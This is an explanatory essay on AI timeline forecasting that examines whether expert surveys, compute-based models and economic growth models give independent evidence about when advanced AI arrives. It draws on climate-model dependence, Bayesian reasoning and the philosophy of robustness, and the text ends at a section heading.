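# Combining expert surveys, compute trends and economic models into one AI timeline forecast, and how independent the three inputs are

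## Three kinds of AI forecast and the argument from their agreement

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or influence. Properly stated, it gives the probability that this will have happened by each future year, rather than a single date. These probabilities form a rising curve on a graph. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could outperform people at every task.

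The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, so the forecaster thinks the event is about as likely to come before that year as after it. The median doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Two forecasters can both have a median of 2047 when one is nearly certain that the event will happen within five years of that date and the other sees a real chance that it will happen in 2027 and a real chance that it won't happen until the next century. Some curves never reach 50% within the period the forecaster covers, so they have no median to compare with others.

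### How forecasters arrive at a curve

Most AI timeline forecasts come from asking experts, from extrapolating computing power and AI capability, or from economics.

Surveys collect judgment. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. An earlier round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents, about a fifth of the researchers contacted. Respondents choose what to base their answers on, which could be years of laboratory work, a chart of falling chip prices, or somebody else's published forecast. Grace and colleagues caution that experts in AI research aren't necessarily experts in forecasting it. Platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the predictions of thousands of volunteers, gather judgment in much the same way.

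Forecasts from computing power are based on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training is the expensive stage in which a system learns its tasks through extensive trial and error. A developer can use more compute in training by spending more money or by buying chips with better price-performance, the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Better methods also let a system reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is called algorithmic progress, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a developer doubles its budget, price-performance rises by half, and better methods halve the compute a task requires, then physical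 compute triples and effective compute grows sixfold.

The landmark forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate a training requirement, the compute sufficient to train the AI in question, and then worked out when someone could afford that much. Other researchers extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. The testing organization METR tracks each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

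Economic forecasts start from world output instead of AI systems. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares two long trends. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, which suggests similar growth ahead. But growth of the whole world economy has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years, and extending that trend implies that it will speed up again within decades. Growth theory suggests AI could cause this acceleration, because if machines can replace workers, more output pays for more machines, which produce more output. Davidson found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible, so this kind of work is more useful for judging whether a dramatic forecast is outlandish than for supplying a date.

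### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Each of these groups forecasts a different event. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked other respondents about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both sets of respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor, though the two events sound almost identical. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

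The meaning of "transformative AI" is less settled. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant this as a mostly less demanding standard than HLMI, because AI that was superb at scientific research and poor at much else could still cause such a transition. In 2021, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky focused instead on systems that could automate essentially all the human work that drives science and technology forward. Cotra had by then defined it as AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative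 AI"* that most people who came across Karnofsky's 2016 definition misunderstood it.

Explosive growth means growth of the world economy above 30% a year. Davidson writes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the world economy has doubled every 20 to 30 years since 1900 and would double every two or three years under explosive growth.

These events can be placed in three stages, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND. First, a capability exists, probably only inside the company that built it. Then firms deploy it in products and everyday work. Last, its effects begin to appear in productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades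 after the first adoption of electricity. The gaps may be much shorter for software, and Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

HLMI belongs to the first stage and explosive growth to the last. Going by the wording of the question, full automation of labor also belongs to the first stage, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring deployment, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents read it that way. Transformative AI is harder to place, because it is defined by its effects on the world but forecasters usually date it from the moment the system exists. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* makes the same distinction, noting that such a system sitting in a laboratory would not yet have transformed anything. Strictly speaking, Cotra's curve concerns something earlier than all of these. According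 to Rose Hadshar's review with the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra modeled when the required compute would become attainable, which leaves open whether anyone would then succeed in building the AI.

### Karnofsky's table

The best-known comparison of the three kinds of forecast is a summary table in Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021), part of a blog series arguing that this could be the most important century in history. The table's dated entries are below, followed by Karnofsky's own overall estimate.

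| Line of evidence | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Base rates | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Growth history | – | explosive growth starting between 2043 and 2065 | – |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The survey figures come from the 2017 round with 352 respondents. The growth entry is an extrapolation of economic history by David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's. The base rates come from another report by Davidson, which imagines a forecaster who has been isolated since AI research began and hears only how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded yet. That is little information to forecast from, so the ranges are wide. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative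 AI* gives them as 1–18% by 2036 and 5–35% by 2100. Karnofsky's full table also has undated entries on whether any one century is likely to be the most important and on how badly past AI hype has misled people.

Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that the table simplifies by presenting one unified set of probabilities. The survey respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, Cotra estimated when the compute for transformative AI, defined by its effect on economic growth, would become affordable, and Roodman's figures are for the world economy and don't include AI. Karnofsky argues that the other forecasts generally refer to something at least as capable as science-automating AI, so if anything they put its arrival too late. This argument is reasonable for HLMI but weaker for Roodman's figures, because they describe an economy rather than a machine.

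### The argument in four steps

Someone who looks down the column for 2060 can easily reason as follows. A poll of researchers, a calculation about brains and chips, and 10,000 years of economic history all point to somewhere around the middle of this century. Methods that different would hardly land together by luck. So the middle of the century is probably about right. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

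1. The forecasts concern the same event.
2. They agree about when it is likely to happen.
3. Their errors are independent, meaning that knowing how far one forecast misses says nothing about how far another misses.
4. So we may be much surer of the shared date than any one of the forecasts allows.

The conclusion is attractive because a single forecast can settle so little. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique that went back to the underlying reports, reports that Cotra thought a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2090 could be plausible. If other methods with unrelated weaknesses repeatedly gave dates near 2055, a much narrower range would seem justified.

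Davidson made a version of this argument in 2021, writing that Cotra's probabilities were "broadly consistent" with expert surveys and with plausible base rates. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues made a related argument, based on forecasts moving earlier across methods they called independent. Convergence Analysis found that most recent medians for transformative AI fell within the next 10 to 40 years, but warned against making too much of the similarity, partly because forecasters may be following one another.

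Karnofsky's dates now look too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges a timeline centered on the 2050s no longer plausible and places most current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The change in dates doesn't affect the logic of his argument. If today's surveys, compute models and economic models all clustered around 2032, someone could use the same four steps to conclude that 2032 was a safe bet, and the same premises would need checking.

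All three premises have to hold. If the forecasts are about different events, similar dates can be a sign of conflict. For example, if deployment takes decades, HLMI in 2060 and explosive growth in 2050 cannot both be good central guesses, unless something other than AI drives the growth. If the forecasts disagree, the argument has nothing to explain. If they are not independent, their agreement may come from a shared mistake, as when two surveyors get the same wrong length for a field because they used the same stretched tape.

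Independence is the hardest of the three premises to define, so the next section explains what it requires. The three sections after that cover surveys, computing power and capability trends, and economic models. They describe what each forecast measures and what goes into it, which matters for all three premises. A section on shared assumptions about computing power then tests independence directly, and another checks whether the forecasts agree, and about what event. The last two sections, on combining the forecasts and on what the combined evidence supports, assess how much of step 4 still holds.

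Karnofsky claimed much less than step 4. His overall estimate is no more precise than its inputs, and his two thirds by 2100 is lower than both the survey figure and Cotra's. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explains his 50% by 2060. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which he would normally translate into 60–65%, but he lowered the figure because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof. He could sympathize with anyone who said 25% or 75% for 2060, and for 2100 he could tolerate estimates from one in three to about 90%. Someone who believed that several independent methods had converged would have no reason to accept such a wide range.

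Karnofsky also did not give the rows equal standing. His probabilities rested largely on biological anchors. He wrote in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that the survey was consistent with his own numbers "though potentially not very informative", because the researchers gave much later dates when asked a slightly different question, which suggested to him that they hadn't thought very hard. He used the base rates and the growth history to judge how strong the case for transformative AI would have to be, and said that he was not offering the growth projection as a mainline forecast. His use of the table was closer to one forecast with three checks on whether it was crazy than to four forecasts of one thing. He never stated what weight each row received, so the 2022 critique had to try to reconstruct his estimate with a formula.

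By the critique's count, six of the nine pieces linked in Karnofsky's table are Open Philanthropy analyses. Among the four dated rows, only the survey came from outside the organization. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and left in 2024, was its co-chief executive when he published the table, as he disclosed directly beneath it. The people involved also worked closely together. In his growth report, Davidson thanks Karnofsky for prompting the investigation, Cotra for "extensive guidance" and Roodman for reviewing drafts in depth.

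None of this makes the reports wrong. Open Philanthropy sent several of them to outside reviewers, including machine learning researchers for biological anchors and economists for Davidson's growth report, though Roodman's extrapolation had no such review of its own. But someone checking one report for mistakes has no particular reason to notice that three reports rely on the same idea. Karnofsky's May 2016 estimate in the table, at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, also predates the survey, Cotra's report, the base rates and Roodman's extrapolation. In 2021, his overall estimate for 2036 was "more than a 10% chance". The closeness of the numbers can't settle whether four separate lines of evidence supported an early hunch, or whether the hunch and the circle of colleagues who shared it influenced which questions the reports took up and which answers seemed reasonable.

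## What makes two forecasts independent

The argument from agreement works only if the forecasts' errors are independent. Suppose someone knows the true date on which AI will match human workers and learns that one forecast is twelve years too late. If this makes her expect the other forecast to be late as well, their errors are dependent, and the pair provides less evidence than two independent forecasts would.

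Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, put this formally, after complaining that climate researchers often mention independence and rarely define it. Let S be the unknown quantity, and let A and B be two pieces of evidence about it. A and B are conditionally independent given S when

P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the same as requiring that P(A | B and S) = P(A | S). In words, once we know S, learning B doesn't help us predict A. For AI timelines, S is the true date and A and B are two forecasts of it.

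Without the words "given S", two forecasts would be independent only if seeing one gave no information about the other. No two decent forecasts could meet that condition, because both track the truth, just as two good thermometers in one room show similar readings. Annan and Hargreaves criticize a proposal to give less weight to climate models that resemble each other, since it would penalize models that agree because they are accurate. In their own data, models from two research centers produced unusually similar temperature maps although the models had no obvious common origin.

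Forecasts can also disagree and still share an error. If the true date is 2035 and two forecasts give 2045 and 2055, they are ten years apart, but both are late, perhaps for the same reason. So comparing dates can't settle whether forecasts are independent, and we have to look at what went into them.

Whether two forecasts are independent also depends on what the person judging them knows. Annan and Hargreaves treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, so A and B are independent for a researcher who doesn't know how to use B to predict A better. In their words, "ignorance implies independence". This is correct as probability theory but awkward to rely on, since someone who has read only the headline dates of two forecasts will find them independent simply because he hasn't read further.

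### How forecasts come to share errors

Suppose two analysts each fit a trend to the size of past AI training runs, using the same public table. If the table leaves out the largest runs because companies kept them secret, both trends start too low and both dates come out too late. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper on how to merge expert opinions, studies this kind of dependence between experts who share information and describes its effects as sometimes surprising. A third analyst using the same table would help catch mistakes in the curve-fitting but would not correct for the missing runs.

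Shared assumptions are harder to spot, because the forecasts can look unrelated. One analyst counts chips and another models the growth of the world economy. They share no data, but both assume that computing will keep getting cheaper at its past rate. If the price falls more slowly, both forecasts will be too early.

Annan and Hargreaves illustrated this with estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They considered two kinds of evidence, the warming of the 20th century and the cooling of the last ice age. Pollution particles make the first harder to interpret, and atmospheric dust does the same for the second. In a simple simulated climate with the sensitivity fixed at 3.5 °C, they let the effects of particles and dust vary separately, and the ice-age cooling didn't help predict how far the 20th-century warming would stray from its expected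 value. When they instead assumed that particles and dust had the same effect, whatever its size, the errors in the two kinds of evidence were strongly correlated.

The ice-age and 20th-century studies each looked the same as before the change when checked separately. The dependence showed up only when Annan and Hargreaves ran both through one model and examined their errors together. Anyone can run a similar test on two AI forecasts by changing the assumed price of computing and seeing whether both dates move. A later section does this for real forecasts.

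Errors also spread between people. A survey respondent who has no firm view may remember the date from a famous report and give a similar one. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025), a philosophical paper on agreement between models, describes an extreme case in which a detective questions a room full of people who have all committed to giving the same answer, whether or not they saw the murder. The first answer gives the detective some evidence, but the others add nothing. Real respondents don't usually agree on an answer in advance, so deference tends to be partial and hard to measure. Two forecasts by a single author can also share errors, even if they use different methods, because she brings the same hunches about which answers look sensible to both.

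Two forecasts are most directly dependent when one is an input to the other. Suppose an economist takes 2045 from someone else's forecast of human-level AI, adds five years for companies to adopt it, and publishes 2050 as the date when growth takes off. Any error in the 2045 date carries over to the 2050 date. The economist may have added evidence about the five-year delay but has added none about the 2045 date, so the apparent agreement between the technical and economic forecasts is no reason to be more confident in 2045.

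### Three reports and a 20% prior

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will match human workers by 2040. This is her prior, the probability she assigns before seeing any evidence. She then reads three reports that each favor the event 3 to 1, meaning each report is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't.

It's easiest to work in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If the reports are conditionally independent, Bayes' theorem lets her multiply the odds by three for each one:

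- after one report, 3 to 4, or about 43%
- after two reports, 9 to 4, or about 69%
- after three reports, 27 to 4, or about 87%

If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the forecaster should stay at 43% and consider the event somewhat unlikely. The same three reports would make her fairly confident of it if they were independent.

She will rarely know for certain whether the reports are copies, and even a small chance that they are can lower her answer a lot. Suppose each report is favorable 75% of the time if the event is coming and 25% of the time if it isn't, which gives the same 3 to 1. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that all three are one report repeated, her answer falls from 87% to about 74%. At a 50% chance it falls to 52%. This happens because three independent reports would all be wrong only once in 64 times, so when all three are wrong, copying is a likely explanation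 even if it is rare.

### What an average gains

Many people who have several forecast dates will average them. Suppose there are n forecasts, all with the same typical error, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no linear connection, and 1 means that they move in lockstep. If σ² is the variance of each forecast's error (the average squared miss, when the misses have no overall lean), then the variance of the average's error is

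σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent forecasts would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources, which is how many fully independent forecasts the set is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three forecasts with r = 0.8 are worth 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent forecasts. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.8 no number of forecasts is worth more than 1.25 independent ones.

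| Correlation of errors | Three forecasts are worth | Ten forecasts are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

If each forecast typically misses by 10 years, the average of three independent forecasts typically misses by about 5.8 years. If the forecasts' errors are correlated at r = 0.8, the average typically misses by about 9.3 years, and adding more equally correlated forecasts can't reduce that below about 8.9.

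The limit exists because each forecast's error has two parts, one shared by all the forecasts and one specific to that forecast. Averaging cancels the specific parts, since some make a forecast too early and others too late, but it doesn't reduce the shared part. At r = 0.8, the shared part makes up 80% of each forecast's error variance.

A large shared error also makes forecasts cluster. In the ten-year example, the forecasts scatter around their common center by only about 4.5 years, while the center is typically off by about 9. We would therefore expect a tight cluster both from accurate independent methods and from methods that share one large mistake.

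The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They started from the joint distribution of the sources' errors, focusing mainly on errors that follow a bell curve. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they derived upper bounds on the precision of the combined information. When the dependence is positive, the value of each extra source can drop very rapidly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), a follow-up in the same journal, aims to give an intuition for this "surprising" result.

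Finding forecasts with less correlated errors is therefore more useful than finding more forecasts. A hundred forecasts at r = 0.8 are worth just under 1.25 independent ones, while three at r = 0.5 are worth 1.5. Negative correlation is better still, and two forecasts at r = −0.5 are worth four independent ones, because when one is early the other tends to be late.

The effective number also applies to the reader with the 20% prior, at least in a simple case. If errors follow a bell curve and she is choosing between two candidate dates, three equally strong reports with r = 0.8 count as 1.15 independent reports. They would raise her probability to about 47%, compared with 87% if the reports were independent.

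The formula assumes that all the forecasts are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, which won't be true of real forecasts. The larger difficulty is estimating r. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that its merged forecast was quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. An analyst who sets r at 0.3 when it is really 0.8 will be far too confident in the combined forecast.

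### The argument over agreeing models

In the 1960s, the biologist Richard Levins started a debate among scientists and philosophers, which still continues, about how much agreement between models supports their conclusions. Every model of an animal population contains simplifications that its author knows to be false, so it's hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from one of the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a common biological assumption. If the models all led to similar results, he called the result "robust", writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

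In Levins's successful example, three quite different models all implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to cope with a wider range of conditions. In his example of a failure, which is more useful here, two models implied that a species with a higher natural rate of increase will have a smaller average population. Levins found that the two models agreed because they had the same unintended flaw. In their equations, the number that sets how fast a population grows also sets how fast an overcrowded population crashes. Adding a term for extra predators could reverse the result.

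In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) assumed that each route to a conclusion has some probability p of going wrong. If there are m independent routes, they all go wrong with probability p to the power m, so three routes that each fail a quarter of the time fail together once in 64. By contrast, a single argument with ten steps, each 95% likely to hold, holds only about 60% of the time. Wimsatt concluded that fallible thinkers should prefer many short routes to one long one. But he required the routes to be at least partly independent, and he called it "illusory robustness" when people presume independence on thin evidence and turn out to be wrong.

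Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that Levins could not have the independence he wanted, because models that must share a biological assumption are guaranteed not to be independent. The objection is fair, but agreement among the models still supports the claim that the result follows if the shared assumption holds. If the assumption is false, all the models can be wrong together, and we couldn't tell from their agreement. Similarly, several forecasts that all assume enough computing power will produce human-level AI could support a date for reaching that much computing power while leaving the assumption untested.

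Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that varied evidence sometimes confirms a hypothesis less than repeated evidence does. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being sound, in which case it's always right, and otherwise gives a random "yes" one time in five, whatever the truth. If two such sources each give a "yes", the evidence favors the hypothesis by about 5 to 1. If one source gives a "yes" twice, the ratio is about 7 to 1. An unsound source would rarely give two in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the source is sound, and therefore that its answer is right.

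Repeated results from one source can add evidence, but only if the source could have given a different answer. Annan and Hargreaves point out that running one climate model 30 times on the same scenario would give the same answer 30 times, whether the model was good or bad. Rerunning a timeline spreadsheet with the same inputs also gives the same answer, so it adds no evidence.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), the philosopher Jonah Schupbach rejects independence as the right test altogether. His example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown saw it in the pollen of one plant in 1827, then in other pollens and in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Physicists later counted these observations as strong support for the idea that invisible movements inside the fluid cause the jiggling. But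 the experiments were far from independent, because they mostly used the same apparatus, liquid and lighting, so a hidden fault in one would probably have affected the others.

In Schupbach's view, the variety was useful because each new experiment eliminated a rival explanation. If something peculiar to that one plant caused the motion, other pollens would stay still. If a vital force in living matter caused it, particles from the Sphinx would stay still. A new result is valuable when the favored hypothesis predicts it and a surviving rival predicts its absence. It is more valuable if the rival was plausible to begin with and fit the earlier evidence well.

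We can therefore test a second AI forecast by asking which explanations of the first forecast's date it could rule out. Suppose the first forecast gives 2050, and a critic suspects that the date depends on an optimistic assumption about chip prices. A second forecast that also gives 2050 without making that assumption rules out the critic's explanation, but one that shares the assumption can't, however much it differs in other ways.

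Harris doubts that Schupbach's account covers models whose assumptions contradict each other. To explain a model's output by a fact about the world, we must also assume that the model is good enough for the job, and not just by luck. Suppose two models make incompatible assumptions about clouds. If the difference matters, at most one of them can be good enough, so the explanation that both are right for good reasons can't be true. If the difference doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicted that they would disagree. Schupbach's conditions fail in both cases. Harris adds that they also fail for someone who doesn't know whether the difference matters, since one of the two cases must hold.

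That last step seems hasty. Someone who is unsure gives some probability to both the favored explanation and its rival, so seeing the second model agree should make him think it likelier that the difference doesn't matter. People are usually unsure in this way about AI forecasts, because few know in advance which assumptions drive a date.

Harris also suggests how agreement between incompatible models could help. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw the murder. Everyone names the same suspect, and nobody has colluded. The detective should become more confident, because the real witness is among them. Similarly, agreement across many models could make it more likely that at least one good model supports the result. But this works only if the set includes a good model and the models weren't bound to agree. Agreement among forecasts that all omit the same possibility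 gives no such reason for confidence.

*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) argues that a well-known defense of robustness relied on a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't have. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts the criticism but argues that agreement can still raise confidence a little without independence, while high confidence requires showing that all the false assumptions are independent. Step 4 of the argument about AI timelines is a claim of high confidence, so it needs that independence.

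### Counting climate models

Climate science is a good place to try these ideas because researchers can measure models' errors against the observed climate. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, checked how well 24 leading climate models reproduced the climate of 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and wind. The 24 models would count as 24 independent models if their error maps had nothing in common, and as one if the maps were identical.

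Pennell and Reichler subtracted the error pattern common to all the models, then used two methods to estimate how many independent models the remaining errors represented. One method gave about nine and the other about 7.5. When they left the common error in, the second method gave only three or four. Even that is higher than the averaging formula would give, because the second method squares the correlations. If every pair among 24 models had errors correlated at 0.5, the second method would give 3.6 independent models and the averaging formula would give 1.9.

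Annan and Hargreaves argue against the larger counts of independent models. If the models contained eight independent estimates, scattered evenly around the truth, the chance that all eight fell on the same side of it would be 1 in 128. The models' range for climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then contain the true value with about 99% confidence. Annan and Hargreaves don't find this realistic, given the limitations that all climate models share. The problem is that Pennell and Reichler subtracted the models' common error before counting. Their count therefore measures variety among the models, but confidence about the real climate depends on the error they removed.

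Shared code explained only part of the dependence among the climate models. Some research centers had contributed several versions of a model, and some had borrowed each other's components. Pennell and Reichler found nine pairs of models with clearly similar errors, and all nine were related in one of these ways. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, found the same similarities among related models by comparing their temperature and rainfall patterns. Yet when Pennell and Reichler removed six of the related models, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the dependence was spread across the whole set, including models from teams with no code in common. Pennell and Reichler's likely explanation is that modelers everywhere use similar resolutions, similar numerical methods and similar approximations for processes too small to simulate. Removing obvious duplicates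 from a list of AI forecasts, such as two by the same author, might likewise leave most of the dependence in place.

Annan and Hargreaves conclude that it makes no sense to treat climate models as independent estimates of reality. They suggest treating the models as samples of what climate scientists collectively understand. On this view, agreement between models shows that the scientists' understanding is consistent, but that understanding could still be wrong.

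Pennell and Reichler could measure climate models' errors because the climate of 1979 to 1999 had already happened. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet measure the errors in forecasts of its date or calculate r from a track record. The only way to estimate r is to examine what each forecast depends on.

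## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Surveys are the hardest kind of AI forecast to check for shared assumptions, because respondents give dates but seldom reasons. We can still examine who answers, what the researchers ask, and how they combine thousands of replies into one curve. It is harder to tell how much the replies add to what public charts and reports already show.

### How answers become a curve

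The largest regular survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six AI publication venues, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and respondents received about $50, because the team wanted replies from people with no particular interest in AI risk.

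About 15% of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, but the same review suggests about 10% for invitation lists this long. A low rate distorts the result only if the people who didn't reply would have answered differently. AI Impacts looked up details of many of them and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply. Those who did reply expected HLMI sooner than other respondents, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

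Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve. Among those asked for years, the median answers on HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts estimates the rest of each respondent's curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start from zero at the present day. These curves have two adjustable numbers, so they can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 answers and found some bad fits. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, though, the combined result barely changed.

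AI Impacts then combines the individual curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. If one researcher gives 0% by 2040 and another gives 80%, the combined figure is 40%, which neither of them believes. Averaging the years people gave would not work, because a few enormous answers distort the mean. The mean answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was about 457,000 years.

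A median is the obvious alternative, and Adamczewski prefers it, while rating his own confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". He also merges the answers on HLMI and full automation of labor, giving them equal weight. The table compares the results with the published method. (His rerun of that method gives 2110 for full automation, against the 2116 that Grace and colleagues report.)

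| Combined curve, 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The thin band around the combined curve in graphs of the survey shows only how precisely the sample estimates the average, and the range of expert opinion is much wider. In Adamczewski's merged figures, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. On the occupations question alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, and the combined date falls between these two groups.

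### Three rounds of the same questions

AI Impacts has kept its main questions almost identical, so we can compare rounds.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI date moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years in fourteen months. The larger pool of venues in 2023 doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample. A separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress*, is consistent with the earlier stability, since AI Impacts lists its median as 2059. However, that survey used a reworded definition that covered almost all economically relevant tasks, and AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022)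 that much of the data isn't directly comparable.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected wait for HLMI, measured from the survey date, fell from about 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Both waits shrank by about 35%, although different respondents answered the two questions and their dates were decades apart. Thirty-two narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics competition, appeared in both rounds. On average they moved only one year earlier, and eleven of them moved later. This pattern looks more like a general change in how close advanced AI felt than like thousands of people revising separate technical estimates. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and may have been good evidence, but everyone saw it, so the respondents' revisions were probably not independent.

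The 2023 answers appeared in a journal two years later, in October 2025. At that time, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 round as "coming soon." Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey.

### One event, two dates

AI Impacts words its questions in several ways and assigns the versions at random. Half the respondents estimate the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years), and the other half name the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities). Both formats describe the same probability curve, so the answers should agree. In 2023, however, the fixed-years group put the 50% point 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. The fixed-years group also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

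Question wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of full automation of labor. The median respondent asked for a year thought it 50% likely within 70 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it 10% within 50 years. Asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes it will, which probably nudges people toward earlier dates.

The forecasts for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues suggest two differences between the questions that might matter. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And respondents asked about full automation first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job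 likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a hard case may well lead people to give a later date. That job would also delay HLMI, but the HLMI group wasn't asked to think about it.

If the two questions describe one event, at least one of the averages must be wrong by 35 years or more. A bigger sample would not fix this, because a question's wording shifts the answers of everyone who sees it in the same direction. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on this question is "undefined or unstable", and the survey results support something close to it. Most respondents probably had no date in mind until the survey asked for one, and based their answer on whatever the question brought to mind. Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

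This matters for the argument from agreement because readers almost always see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for human-level performance, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the full-automation date. Karnofsky's table also used HLMI. A survey median near 2060 was close to Cotra's date in the 2050s, but the same respondents' answers about full automation would have put the median in the next century.

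### Forecasters who answer every month

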